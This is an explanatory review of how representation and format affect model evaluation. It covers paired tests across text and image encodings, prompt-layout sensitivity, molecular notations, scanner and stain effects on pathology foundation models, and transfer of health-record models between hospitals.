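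Statistical audits look for subtler traces, such as a model assigning a document a higher probability than expected. Testing an audit requires knowing which documents a model was trained on, so *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) uses 11 models with public training data, the largest with 14 billion parameters. It is uncertain how well such audits work on much larger closed models. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) finds weaker signals for pre-training documents than for those used in later training. It also warns that differences in topic, date or source can be mistaken for exposure.

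Auditors test whether a model was trained on particular documents by comparing them with similar documents it has not seen. For a medical model, *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) compares images from the training collection with images from another radiology collection. This is the right control for detecting copies, but it cannot detect domain contamination, because the model may be equally familiar with radiology in both sets.

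Privately written tests have the same limitation. They keep the answers off the web unless someone leaks them, but the model may still have been trained on other tests in the same format. An outsider who wants to test an unfamiliar representation has to invent one and keep it private as well.

Developers could settle much of the question of what counts as unseen for their models without releasing their training data. The annotator for Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled between 750 and 1,000 images an hour, so the 19,000 labels behind the estimate for LAION took about 19 to 25 hours. A company could label a sample of its training data in the same way and publish the share of each style or format, so benchmark builders would know which ones they can still hold out.

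## How can representation be tested while the content stays the same?

A paired test presents each problem in two or more encodings and compares the model's answers problem by problem. Researchers check that each version contains the information the model needs, and give the model each version separately so that it can't copy its answer from another. Every encoding uses the same problems, so none has a harder set, whereas two different datasets, such as Cora and DBLP, can differ in difficulty.

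### Accuracy gap, agreement and worst-format accuracy

The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy in one version minus its accuracy in the other. Agreement is the share of problems on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in both versions. Worst-format accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across the encodings tested. This measure matters most to a company whose customers choose the format.

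Accuracy can be equal even when agreement is low. Suppose two models read 100 medical notes, once typed and once scanned, and say whether the patient has an appointment within a month.

| Number of notes (invented) | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 78 | 64 |
| Right only when typed | 2 | 16 |
| Right only when scanned | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong in both versions | 18 | 4 |
| **Accuracy, typed and scanned** | **80% and 80%** | **80% and 80%** |
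| **Agreement** | **96%** | **68%** |

Neither model has an accuracy gap, and both have a worst-format accuracy of 80%. But the format changes Model D's answer on 32 notes and Model C's on 4. Model D's answers agree across formats no more often than those of two unrelated readers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If the hospital scanned its archive, Model D would start making errors on some patients it used to get right, although its average accuracy would stay the same.

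High agreement can hide errors, because a model can make the same mistakes in both versions. If the hospital ran both versions and sent every disagreement to a nurse, the nurse would not see 4 of Model D's errors and 18 of Model C's. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, call identical wrong answers "false consistency". They trained models to respond alike to two notations for the same molecule. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreement on a dataset of drug side effects rose from 61.3% to 77.7%, but accuracy stayed at 55.7% with one notation and rose only from 62.0% to 65.7% with the other.

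Agreement also needs to be corrected for chance. When GPT-2 predicted whether molecules were active against HIV, its two answers for each molecule matched 97.3% of the time. Yan and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 91.1% agreement, because the model gave most molecules the same label.

The gap depends only on the problems the model gets right in exactly one version. If the model gets b of the n problems right only in the first version and c only in the second, the gap is (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.

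*AcuityBench* (2026) applied this test to 527 medical cases in which models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Each case came in a question-and-answer version and a conversational one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% on the questions and 72.7% on the conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the conversations (78.0% against 70.8%). GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both. Its p-value of 0.919, however, implies that b and c were both 48, so the version determined whether GPT-5.4 was right in 96 cases, or 18% of the total. (When b equals c, the version of the test used here reduces to 1/(b + c), which makes it possible to work backwards.)

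A conversation changes the task as well as its encoding, so these results do not isolate representation. Turning a multiple-choice question into a true/false, fill-in or open-ended one, as in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, also changes the task. For example, the expected score from guessing is 25% with four options, 50% on true/false questions and almost zero on open-ended questions.

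Most language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to a question even when its encoding stays the same. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models each question five times in each format. In 42.3% of cases, the five runs produced more than one answer. Researchers should therefore first measure the disagreement between repeated runs of one version, and attribute only disagreement beyond that level to the encoding.

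### Chess, chemistry, music and graphs in text and pictures

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) ran a paired test in four fields that have standard notations in both text and pictures.

| Field | Text version | Picture version | One of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN, a line of letters and digits | Board diagram | Find a piece that attacks two others at once |
| Chemistry | SMILES, a string of atoms and bonds | Structural diagram | Count the carbon atoms |
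| Music | ABC notation | Sheet music | Count the measures |
| Graph theory | Matrix showing which nodes are linked | Drawing of nodes and edges | Count the paths between two nodes |

Each task has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options, for a total of 3,200 questions. Standard software drew the pictures from the text versions. Both versions presented the question and options as text, so only the format of the board, molecule, tune or graph changed. A third version included both the text and the picture.

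Tang and colleagues avoided pictures of text, such as the image versions in *VISTA-Bench*. A screenshot keeps the same symbols in the same order, so it mainly tests whether a model can read them. A chess diagram instead shows the position through the arrangement of pieces on a board. Comparing results from the diagram and the notation can therefore show whether a model reasons equally well about the same position in two quite different forms. However, a gap between the results is harder to explain, because it could come from seeing the picture, parsing the notation or the different steps that each version requires.

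Eighteen of the 21 models were more accurate with text. The average gap across all 21 was 9.5 points. The three exceptions were small models that scored between 29% and 35% in both versions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Text (%) | Pictures (%) | Gap (points) | Agreement (%) | Agreement expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 13.4 | 63.0 | 53.9 |
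| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7 | 57.8 | 24.9 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 7.2 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36.3 | 35.4 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 26.6 |

The last column adapts a baseline from Tang and colleagues to models whose accuracy differs between the two versions. If a model is right with probability p in text and q in pictures, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the two answers match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy differs by less than a point between the two versions, but its answers match on only about a third of the questions.

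For the five models in the table, agreement between the two versions was 7 to 11 points above this baseline. This small excess is weak evidence that the models reason the same way about both versions, because some questions are easy in any notation and even two unrelated models would tend to get the same ones right. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, so random variation between runs may have lowered agreement.

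When GPT-5 and Claude models read the text versions, models from the two companies agreed with each other on 64% to 75% of questions, but no model's own answers to the text and picture versions agreed on more than 63%. Part of this difference is due to the models' higher accuracy with text, since models that are usually right must often agree.

The average gaps hide large differences between fields. GPT-5 did slightly better with pictures in chess (74.6% against 71.0%), but in music it scored 80.6% with text and 34.3% with sheet music. Tang and colleagues write that in both chess and chemistry, models often did as well with pictures as with text, or slightly better. Their results support this for chess, but in chemistry all ten commercial models did better with text.

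In the graph results, all three GPT-5 models scored between 76% and 80% with matrices alone but at least 99% with a matrix and a drawing, even though they read the drawings less accurately than the matrices. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97.4% with matrices alone. Having both versions may have helped the GPT-5 models, but a fault in how one of the four text tasks was presented or scored could produce similar numbers.

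### Why the models made mistakes

Tang and colleagues identify one source of error in each version. In the text version, errors come from how software splits the input into tokens. In SMILES, a lower-case "c" stands for a carbon atom in certain rings, and the software for Qwen2.5-VL-72B merged "ccc" into a single token. The model counted 7 carbon atoms in a molecule that has 11. In the image version, models divide the picture into square patches, and they sometimes reported edges that did not exist when a patch boundary fell near the crossing of two lines in a graph drawing. Gemma 3 12B counted four paths between a pair of nodes that had only two.

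These examples show that such errors happen, but not how many of the wrong answers they explain. Tang and colleagues tested the first explanation by giving each chess piece its own token. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better tokenization helped, but the model's lack of training on it hurt, so the two effects cancelled out. The experiment can't confirm this because it changed the tokenization and the model's familiarity with it at the same time.

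They also checked whether the results depended on incidental features of the pictures. Changing the resolution of chess diagrams altered the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-VL models by at most 1.6 points, removing the boards' colour by at most 3.1, and turning pictures of molecules upside down by at most 1.9. The checks cover only one family of models and leave out sheet music and graph drawings, where GPT-5 and Claude did much worse than with text in most cases.

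Such a check is more convincing if it includes a change that should affect the result. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well the internal activations of vision models and language models predicted one another for matching photographs and captions. Removing the colour from the photographs or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably weaken the predictions, but deleting the foreground or the background did. The measure was therefore sensitive enough to detect a loss of content, although it does not measure the accuracy of answers.

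The two versions in SEAM are not perfectly equivalent either. For instance, a FEN string records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board does not always show. Tang and colleagues say that such mismatches affect very few questions.

### The layout of a prompt

A typed question can also be encoded in many ways. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied capitalization, spacing, option numbering and the punctuation between a label such as "Passage" and the text after it. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for combining these elements, and counted two layouts as equivalent only if they had the same fields and labels.

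For each of 53 tasks, researchers drew ten prompt layouts at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Trying more layouts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a benchmark should report how many it tried. Testing every layout on every item would take a lot of computation, so the researchers' program uses the results so far to choose which layout to test next. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst.

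The layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so testing every model in a single "neutral" layout would not solve the problem. Similarly, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which no format was best throughout.

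A model's accuracy with its worst prompt format can be much lower than the single score usually reported. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best one.

### Did the answers change, or only the scores?

These are old models, and the way researchers marked their answers may have exaggerated the problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in wording as well as layout. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another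 language model marked Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings of the four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on the same questions. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. This suggests that poor scoring rules were the main problem, and that well-designed rules can score answers as well as a language model can.

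Hua and colleagues conclude that rigid scoring may explain more of the reported sensitivity than any weakness in the models. Their human check supports only part of this. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rest switched between right and wrong at least once, though consistency across 12 templates is a strict requirement. Random sampling can't explain the switches, because the models always chose the most probable next word. So better scoring removed most of the variation in the average scores, but many individual answers still depended on the template, as with Model D.

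Strict scoring is also appropriate for some uses, because a program that expects an exact format may reject a whole reply over a stray symbol that a person could ignore. Mehta tested four older open models on the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions, one of which required JSON. Phi-4 put a code-block marker in front of 85.3% of its JSON answers. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the answers, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Averaged over seven tasks, the difference between Phi-4's best and worst instructions was 76.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B.

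Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which may have cut off some answers, especially when the instructions asked the model to reason first. Across all combinations of model, task and instructions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of answers that a program could read. A benchmark can distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones by reporting separate scores for correctness and readability.

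Evidence from more recent models is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. The leading models scored between 97% and 99% in all three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a test of equivalence ruled out differences of more than two points in every comparison. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference. The smaller models also showed no significant difference, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence. When a model answers almost every question correctly, its scores have little room to vary between conditions, so the result may not extend to harder tests.

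*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that large effects still occur. With the standard prompts of the legal benchmark LegalBench, which include worked examples, GPT-5.4 scored between 36.4% and 66.9% on five tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt, it got 143 of 154 questions right (92.9%). That prompt also left out the worked examples, which can teach a model a format, so layout alone may not explain the improvement.

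### One molecule in several notations

Chemistry is well suited to paired tests because chemists have several exact ways to write a molecule as text. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, can be written as follows:

| Notation | Acetic acid |
|---|---|
| IUPAC name, built by international naming rules | ethanoic acid |
| SMILES | CC(=O)O |
| InChI, an identifier used in databases | InChI=1S/C2H4O2/c1-2(3)4/h1H3,(H,3,4) |
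| MolJSON | A list of four atoms and a list of the three bonds between them |

(SMILES and MolJSON usually leave out hydrogen atoms, because the rules of chemical bonding determine where they go.)

*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) introduced MolJSON and compared it with existing notations. One task used 2,919 molecules that each contained exactly two halogen atoms, such as chlorine or fluorine. The model had to count the bonds on the shortest path between the two. GPT-5 was right for 98.5% of the molecules in MolJSON, 92.2% in SMILES and 82.7% by name, which was its worst-format accuracy. Most of the errors with names came from molecules whose rings share an edge. Runcie and colleagues left out molecules whose three-dimensional arrangement matters, because MolJSON does not record it.

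Earlier models were much less consistent. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4, o3-mini and other models to predict the products of 300 chemical reactions, once from SMILES strings and once from names. After correction for chance, the two predictions agreed at most 1% of the time. o3-mini translated correctly between the two notations in only 0.3% of cases. Runcie and colleagues found that GPT-5 translated about 44% correctly in either direction, on a different set of molecules.

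Testing only one notation can also hide a specialized model's failures in others. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models with nine notations. ChemDFM-R, a model specialized for chemistry, produced valid molecules from descriptions 97.6% of the time in SMILES. It produced none in InChI, MolJSON or CML, which lists atoms and bonds as MolJSON does. GPT-5.4-Mini was slightly worse in SMILES (91.6%) but produced some valid molecules in the notations that list atoms and bonds. A benchmark using only SMILES would have favoured ChemDFM-R.

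### Equal information is not always equally easy to use

Before interpreting a gap, researchers have to check that the encodings contain the same information. Canonical SMILES, one of the nine notations that Raja and colleagues tested, omits the features that distinguish the two mirror-image forms of alanine, an amino acid. Both forms get the same string, so no model could use it to tell them apart.

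Encodings with equal information may differ in length. The median molecule took 28 tokens in SMILES and 101 in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. Mehta reduced such differences between prompts by adding spaces until each had the same number of characters. The token counts still varied, so he repeated the analysis on the cases where they differed by no more than 5%. The average range in accuracy barely changed, from 39.1 to 39.4 points, so prompt length does not explain the effect.

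Notation also affects how much a model writes while reasoning. Raja and colleagues found that notations that list atoms and bonds led to shorter reasoning, even though the notations themselves are long. In the path-counting task, GPT-5 wrote an average of 1,021 tokens with MolJSON and 1,854 with SMILES. Reporting token counts alongside accuracy shows whether a model needed many more tokens in one notation to do equally well in both.

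A model's familiarity with each notation is harder to equalize, because pre-training data contains far more of some notations than others. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which every molecule appeared in both SMILES and IUPAC form. GPT-2 still predicted solubility more accurately from SMILES (mean squared error 1.5) than from IUPAC names (3.3). Equal exposure during fine-tuning did not remove the gap, though pre-training may still have contributed to it.

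Another test uses a newly invented notation. Runcie and colleagues published MolJSON after GPT-5's release, yet GPT-5 performed better with it than with decades-old notations, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. MolJSON was partly familiar to GPT-5, though, because lists in JSON are common on the web.

Researchers can also explain an unfamiliar notation to the model. *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning* (Nam, Sun and Jung, 2026) introduces LAUGHS, a notation that spells out the names of chemical groups. It marks the arrangement of atoms around certain double bonds with "_E" or "_Z", and counting these marks gave the right answer to 99.5% of 200 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 79.5% and 93.0%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Adding two sentences about what the marks meant raised its accuracy to at least 95.5% at every setting, so much of the shortfall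 came from misunderstanding the notation.

One encoding may still leave a model more to work out than another. An InChI string starts with the molecule's formula, so a model can almost copy the number of carbon atoms from it. Raja and colleagues tested 16 models, and InChI was the best notation for counting atoms, or tied for best, with 12 of them. IUPAC names were best or tied for best with all 16 for matching a molecule to a written description. A low score with one notation on one task therefore does not show that a model is generally bad at reading that notation.

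Nam and colleagues isolated the effect of representation by changing one feature of their notation, LAUGHS, at a time. LAUGHS originally represented a benzene ring differently depending on its surroundings. When they marked every such ring with the word "benzene", GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at counting them rose from 86.0% to 95.0%, and it generated 70% fewer tokens. The molecules and the question stayed the same, so the improvement came from making the answer easier to find. Training a reference model on each encoding would also help, by showing how much accuracy is achievable with each.

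Even with these controls, a paired test doesn't test new content. In the notes example, it compares typed medical notes with scanned ones but doesn't measure performance on legal notes. A model could give the same answer to every version of a familiar problem and still fail every version of a problem on a new subject. Repeating the pair with a new subject would produce a crossed design only if both subjects used the same two encodings. SEAM covers four fields, but each has its own notations. GPT-5 lost 46 points when sheet music replaced text and gained almost 4 when a chess diagram replaced text, but these results don't show whether the difference comes from music as a subject or from sheet music as a kind of picture.

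## What if the instrument or coding system is the representation?

In medicine, the instrument or coding system often determines the representation when staff first record the data. Software can redraw a chess position from its notation, but nobody can turn one hospital's tissue slide into the slide that another hospital would have made. Data from a new hospital also usually comes from different patients. Researchers can partly separate the effect of the representation from the effect of the patients by taking the same mix of cases from each hospital. Recording the same specimen on several instruments separates them more cleanly, but only for the steps that a laboratory can repeat.

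### What changes from one hospital to the next

To make a digital slide, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it to make the cells visible, and scans it. Laboratories differ in how thickly they slice, how long they stain and which scanner they use, so similar tissue can look purple in one hospital's images and pink in another's. These differences in representation can occur alongside differences in content, since the hospitals may also treat patients of different ages or with different diseases.

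Suppose a cancer centre produces purple slides, most of them malignant, and a general hospital produces pink slides, most of them benign. A model trained on both could learn to associate purple with cancer. It would do well overall on new slides from the same two hospitals, because colour would still usually predict the diagnosis, but it would misclassify a benign slide from the cancer centre.

Pathology foundation models are pre-trained on unlabelled patches cut from such slides. As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, this training rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern, so the model can encode stain colour as well as cell shape.

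### PathoROB's balanced samples

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures whether a model's embeddings group image patches by biology or by medical centre. It has four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 centres.

PathoROB balances its datasets so that the medical centre does not predict the biological class. Its Camelyon dataset covers two tissue types (tumour and normal lymph node) from two Dutch hospitals, with 5,100 patches for each combination of tissue type and hospital. Another dataset covers four cancers from four centres, with 360 patches for each combination.

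The benchmark's robustness index depends on each patch's nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. Patches from the same slide do not count as neighbours. For a tumour patch from hospital A, two kinds of neighbour are informative. A tumour patch from hospital B suggests that the model groups by biology, and a normal patch from hospital A suggests that it groups by hospital. The index ignores tumour patches from A, which match on both counts, and normal patches from B, which match on neither. Over all patches,

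RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with other biology from the same centre. If a model has 300 neighbours of the first kind and 100 of the second, its index is 0.75. An index of 1 means that biology always wins, and an index of 0 means that the centre does.

Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

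A low index does not mean that a model fails to recognize tumours. Grisi and colleagues measured the following on Camelyon, classifying each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours:

| Model | Accuracy for tissue type (%) | Accuracy for hospital (%) | Robustness index | Patches that count towards the index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 | 31.4 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 | 13.0 |
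| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.108 | 9.6 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 | 16.9 |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 | 68.0 |

UNI recognizes tissue almost as well as Virchow2, although its index is far lower. Most of a patch's nearest neighbours share both its tissue type and its hospital, and they are enough to classify it correctly. A patch from a new hospital has no such neighbours in the training data, so its classification depends more on which patches the model ranks as next most similar. DINOv2-B, which was never trained on pathology, has a higher index than UNI2-h but is worse at recognizing tumours. The index is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

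The last column shows another weakness. The benchmark's procedure sets the number of neighbours at 11 for Camelyon, and most patches have no informative neighbour among their nearest 11. They drop out, and different patches drop out for different models. Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin that gives every patch a score:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from a different centre, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre. A positive margin means that biology dominates. Models rank in nearly the same order by median margin as by the index (a correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon), but the two measures can differ on whether biology or the centre dominates. Midnight-12k has an index of 0.478, which indicates that the centre slightly dominates,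 but a median margin of 0.11, which indicates that biology does. Even for Virchow2, biology did not dominate for 12.9% of the patches.

Scores also vary greatly between datasets. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports an index for Phikon-v2 of 0.768 on oesophageal tissue and 0.019 on Camelyon.

### From embeddings to wrong diagnoses

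An earlier study by some of the same researchers traced errors back to the hospital. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, classified cancers by the nearest labelled patches and looked at which patches had caused each mistake. If the hospital had no influence, 20% of them would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure for the closest ones was above 95%. (Their robustness index was a different ratio that could exceed 1, so its values are not comparable with PathoROB's.)

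PathoROB also includes a test with deliberately confounded training data. Researchers freeze the foundation model and train a simple classifier on its embeddings. They keep the size of the training set and the totals for each disease and hospital fixed, but gradually increase the correlation between disease and hospital. With 400 slides, they might start with 100 of each combination and end with 200 cancers from hospital A and 200 benign slides from hospital B. They then test the classifier on balanced data. At the final step, disease and hospital both match the training labels perfectly, so the result depends largely on which stands out more in the embeddings.

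BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on prostate biopsies from two centres, using four models that represent whole slides. Averaged over the range of confounding, Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5% of its above-chance accuracy and MOOZY lost 6.5%.

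Among the 20 patch-level models, those with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) at hospitals absent from training. Developers can therefore use a score computed from embeddings to detect the risk of shortcuts before training a classifier, but the score is less reliable for predicting performance at a new hospital, where other things also change.

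Balancing also equalizes only what the labels record. If hospital A's tumours are more advanced than hospital B's, a dataset with equal numbers of tumours from each still differs in content between them. "Medical centre" combines staining, slicing and scanning into one factor. Filiot and colleagues examined Phikon-v2's embeddings of slides from five Camelyon hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while patches from the other two, which each used a different scanner model, formed separate clusters. This suggests that the scanner is responsible, but each of those two scanner models appears at only one hospital, so that hospital's staining could also be responsible.

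### Scanning the same slide several times

Scanning the same slides on different scanners can settle that question, because the tissue, stain and patient stay the same. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same model, which gives an idea of how much devices of the same design differ. The team compared 13 pathology foundation models and one model trained on ordinary photographs, using classifiers trained on a separate American collection to predict tumour grade and three routine markers.

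Most models' embeddings changed noticeably with the scanner, but the classifiers' AUROC stayed largely the same. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the slides, so it doesn't change when all the predicted probabilities shift but the ranking stays the same. For example, a classifier might give cancers probabilities of 0.6 to 0.9 and benign slides 0.1 to 0.4 on one scanner. If a second scanner lowers every cancer's probability by 0.2 and every benign slide's by 0.1, the ranking is still perfect, since the lowest cancer scores 0.4 and the highest benign slide 0.3. But a hospital that flags everything above 0.5 would now miss some cancers. Thiringer and colleagues found shifts in probability that could have this effect, and none of the 14 models was reliably robust to them. A hospital that replaces its scanner may therefore need to choose a new threshold, even if the model's published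 AUROC still holds.

Other repeated-scan results are more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared cancer grades for the same slides on three scanners. Most slides got the same grade on all three. Average agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.905 for a system built on UNI and 0.929 for one built on Virchow2. Most disagreements were by a single grade, which this measure penalizes only lightly. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because a probability can shift without crossing the boundary between two grades. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, also found some models encouragingly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

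Staining and slicing are harder to repeat on the same tissue than scanning. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses a prostate dataset with one standard version and several controlled variants. The scanner variant uses the same tissue spots, scanned on a second machine. The variants with longer staining or thicker slices needed other slices of the same tissue core, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. The scanner comparison changes the magnification as well as the machine, since one scanner magnified the tissue 40 times and the other 80.

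The Stockholm study isolates the scanner's effect but covers only one hospital's slides. To find out whether the scanner matters more for some patients or stains than for others, researchers would need a crossed design, with slides from several hospitals and each slide scanned on every scanner.

### When removing the hospital removes the disease

Training a model until its embeddings no longer reveal which hospital a slide came from can also remove diagnostic information if the hospitals have different patient mixes. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply half the slides, and 90% of A's slides are malignant compared with 10% of B's. Anyone who knows a slide's diagnosis can then guess its hospital correctly 90% of the time, so embeddings that preserve the diagnosis must also reveal something about the hospital.

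Once all information about the hospital is removed from the embeddings, any classifier that uses them alone must label the same share of slides malignant at both hospitals. If that share is 50%, the classifier misses at least 40 of the 90 malignant slides in every 100 at hospital A, and wrongly flags at least 40 of the 90 non-malignant slides in every 100 at hospital B. No other share does better on average, so accuracy across the two hospitals cannot exceed 60%, however good the images are.

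Removing hospital information separately for malignant and benign slides avoids this loss. But this requires labels, and it protects only the information in those labels. If the cancer centre's malignant cases are mostly advanced, the model may still lose information about how advanced a tumour is.

Repeated scans are a safer guide to what to remove, since two scans of one slide cannot differ in patient or disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) introduced a method that uses them. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it pulls together the representations of one specimen on different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens on the same scanner, while training the model to predict a lung cancer mutation. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* reports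 a 27% improvement in generalization across six types of scanner after training on only three. However, if one scanner records finer detail than another, forcing the two representations to match could teach the model to ignore that detail.

So far, removing information about the scanner seems to have done little harm. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to ignore differences in scanning and staining, which raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose for all ten models, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall, and predictions of gene activity improved for nine. They suggest that information about the scanner had mostly acted as noise. Some tasks were exceptions, such as one set of breast cancer slides on which predictions of HER2, a protein that guides treatment, got worse for five models and better for the other five.

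Filiot and colleagues also tested whether a model had become robust by discarding content. They used data from *SCORPION* (2025), which has 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five machines. Given a small piece of tissue from one scanner, the model had to find the same piece in the other scanners' images, among near-identical neighbours. A model that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly insensitive to the scanner but would fail this test. Fine-tuning raised H-Optimus-0's score from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

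### Moving a model between hospitals' records

Health records present the same problem. Foundation models for records learn from sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and blood tests. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) took a model pre-trained on Stanford records and used it at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings for each task using Columbia's labelled patients, and compared it with the same type of model pre-trained at Columbia.

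The Stanford model did consistently worse than the local one, and worse than conventional models trained for each task. Both foundation models were tested on the same Columbia patients, so the gap between them can't be due to Columbia's patients being harder for any model to predict. It also can't be due to a classifier fitted to Stanford's outcomes, since both classifiers were trained on Columbia's.

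The result does not show whether new patients or new recording practices caused the gap. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events a year and Stanford's 28.6. Columbia's patients might be sicker, or its staff might record more of what they do. Jeanselme and colleagues think both probably contributed, and note that they tested only one transferred model at one outside centre.

Codes are the easiest part to separate. *MedRep* (2025) gives the example of two hospitals that store diagnoses in different standard coding systems, one in SNOMED CT and the other in ICD-10. A model trained at the first may not recognize a familiar disease at the second. The usual remedy is canonicalization, converting data to one common format before it reaches the model. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) converts each type of event to a single coding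 system and matches codes from an outside dataset by the similarity of their written descriptions. Running one model on the same patients' records before and after such a conversion would measure the effect of the codes alone, if the conversion did not merge diseases that the task needs to distinguish.

The Columbia study lacks a score for Columbia's patients as Stanford would have recorded them. Translating the codes would only partly fill this gap, because translation can't add test results that nobody entered. Researchers could instead delete events from Columbia's records until they were as sparse as Stanford's. If the Stanford model then did as well as one pre-trained at Columbia on similarly thinned records, record density would be a likely cause of the original difference in performance. But the researchers would have to guess which events Stanford's staff would have left out, and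 for some patients a long list of events is itself a sign of serious illness.

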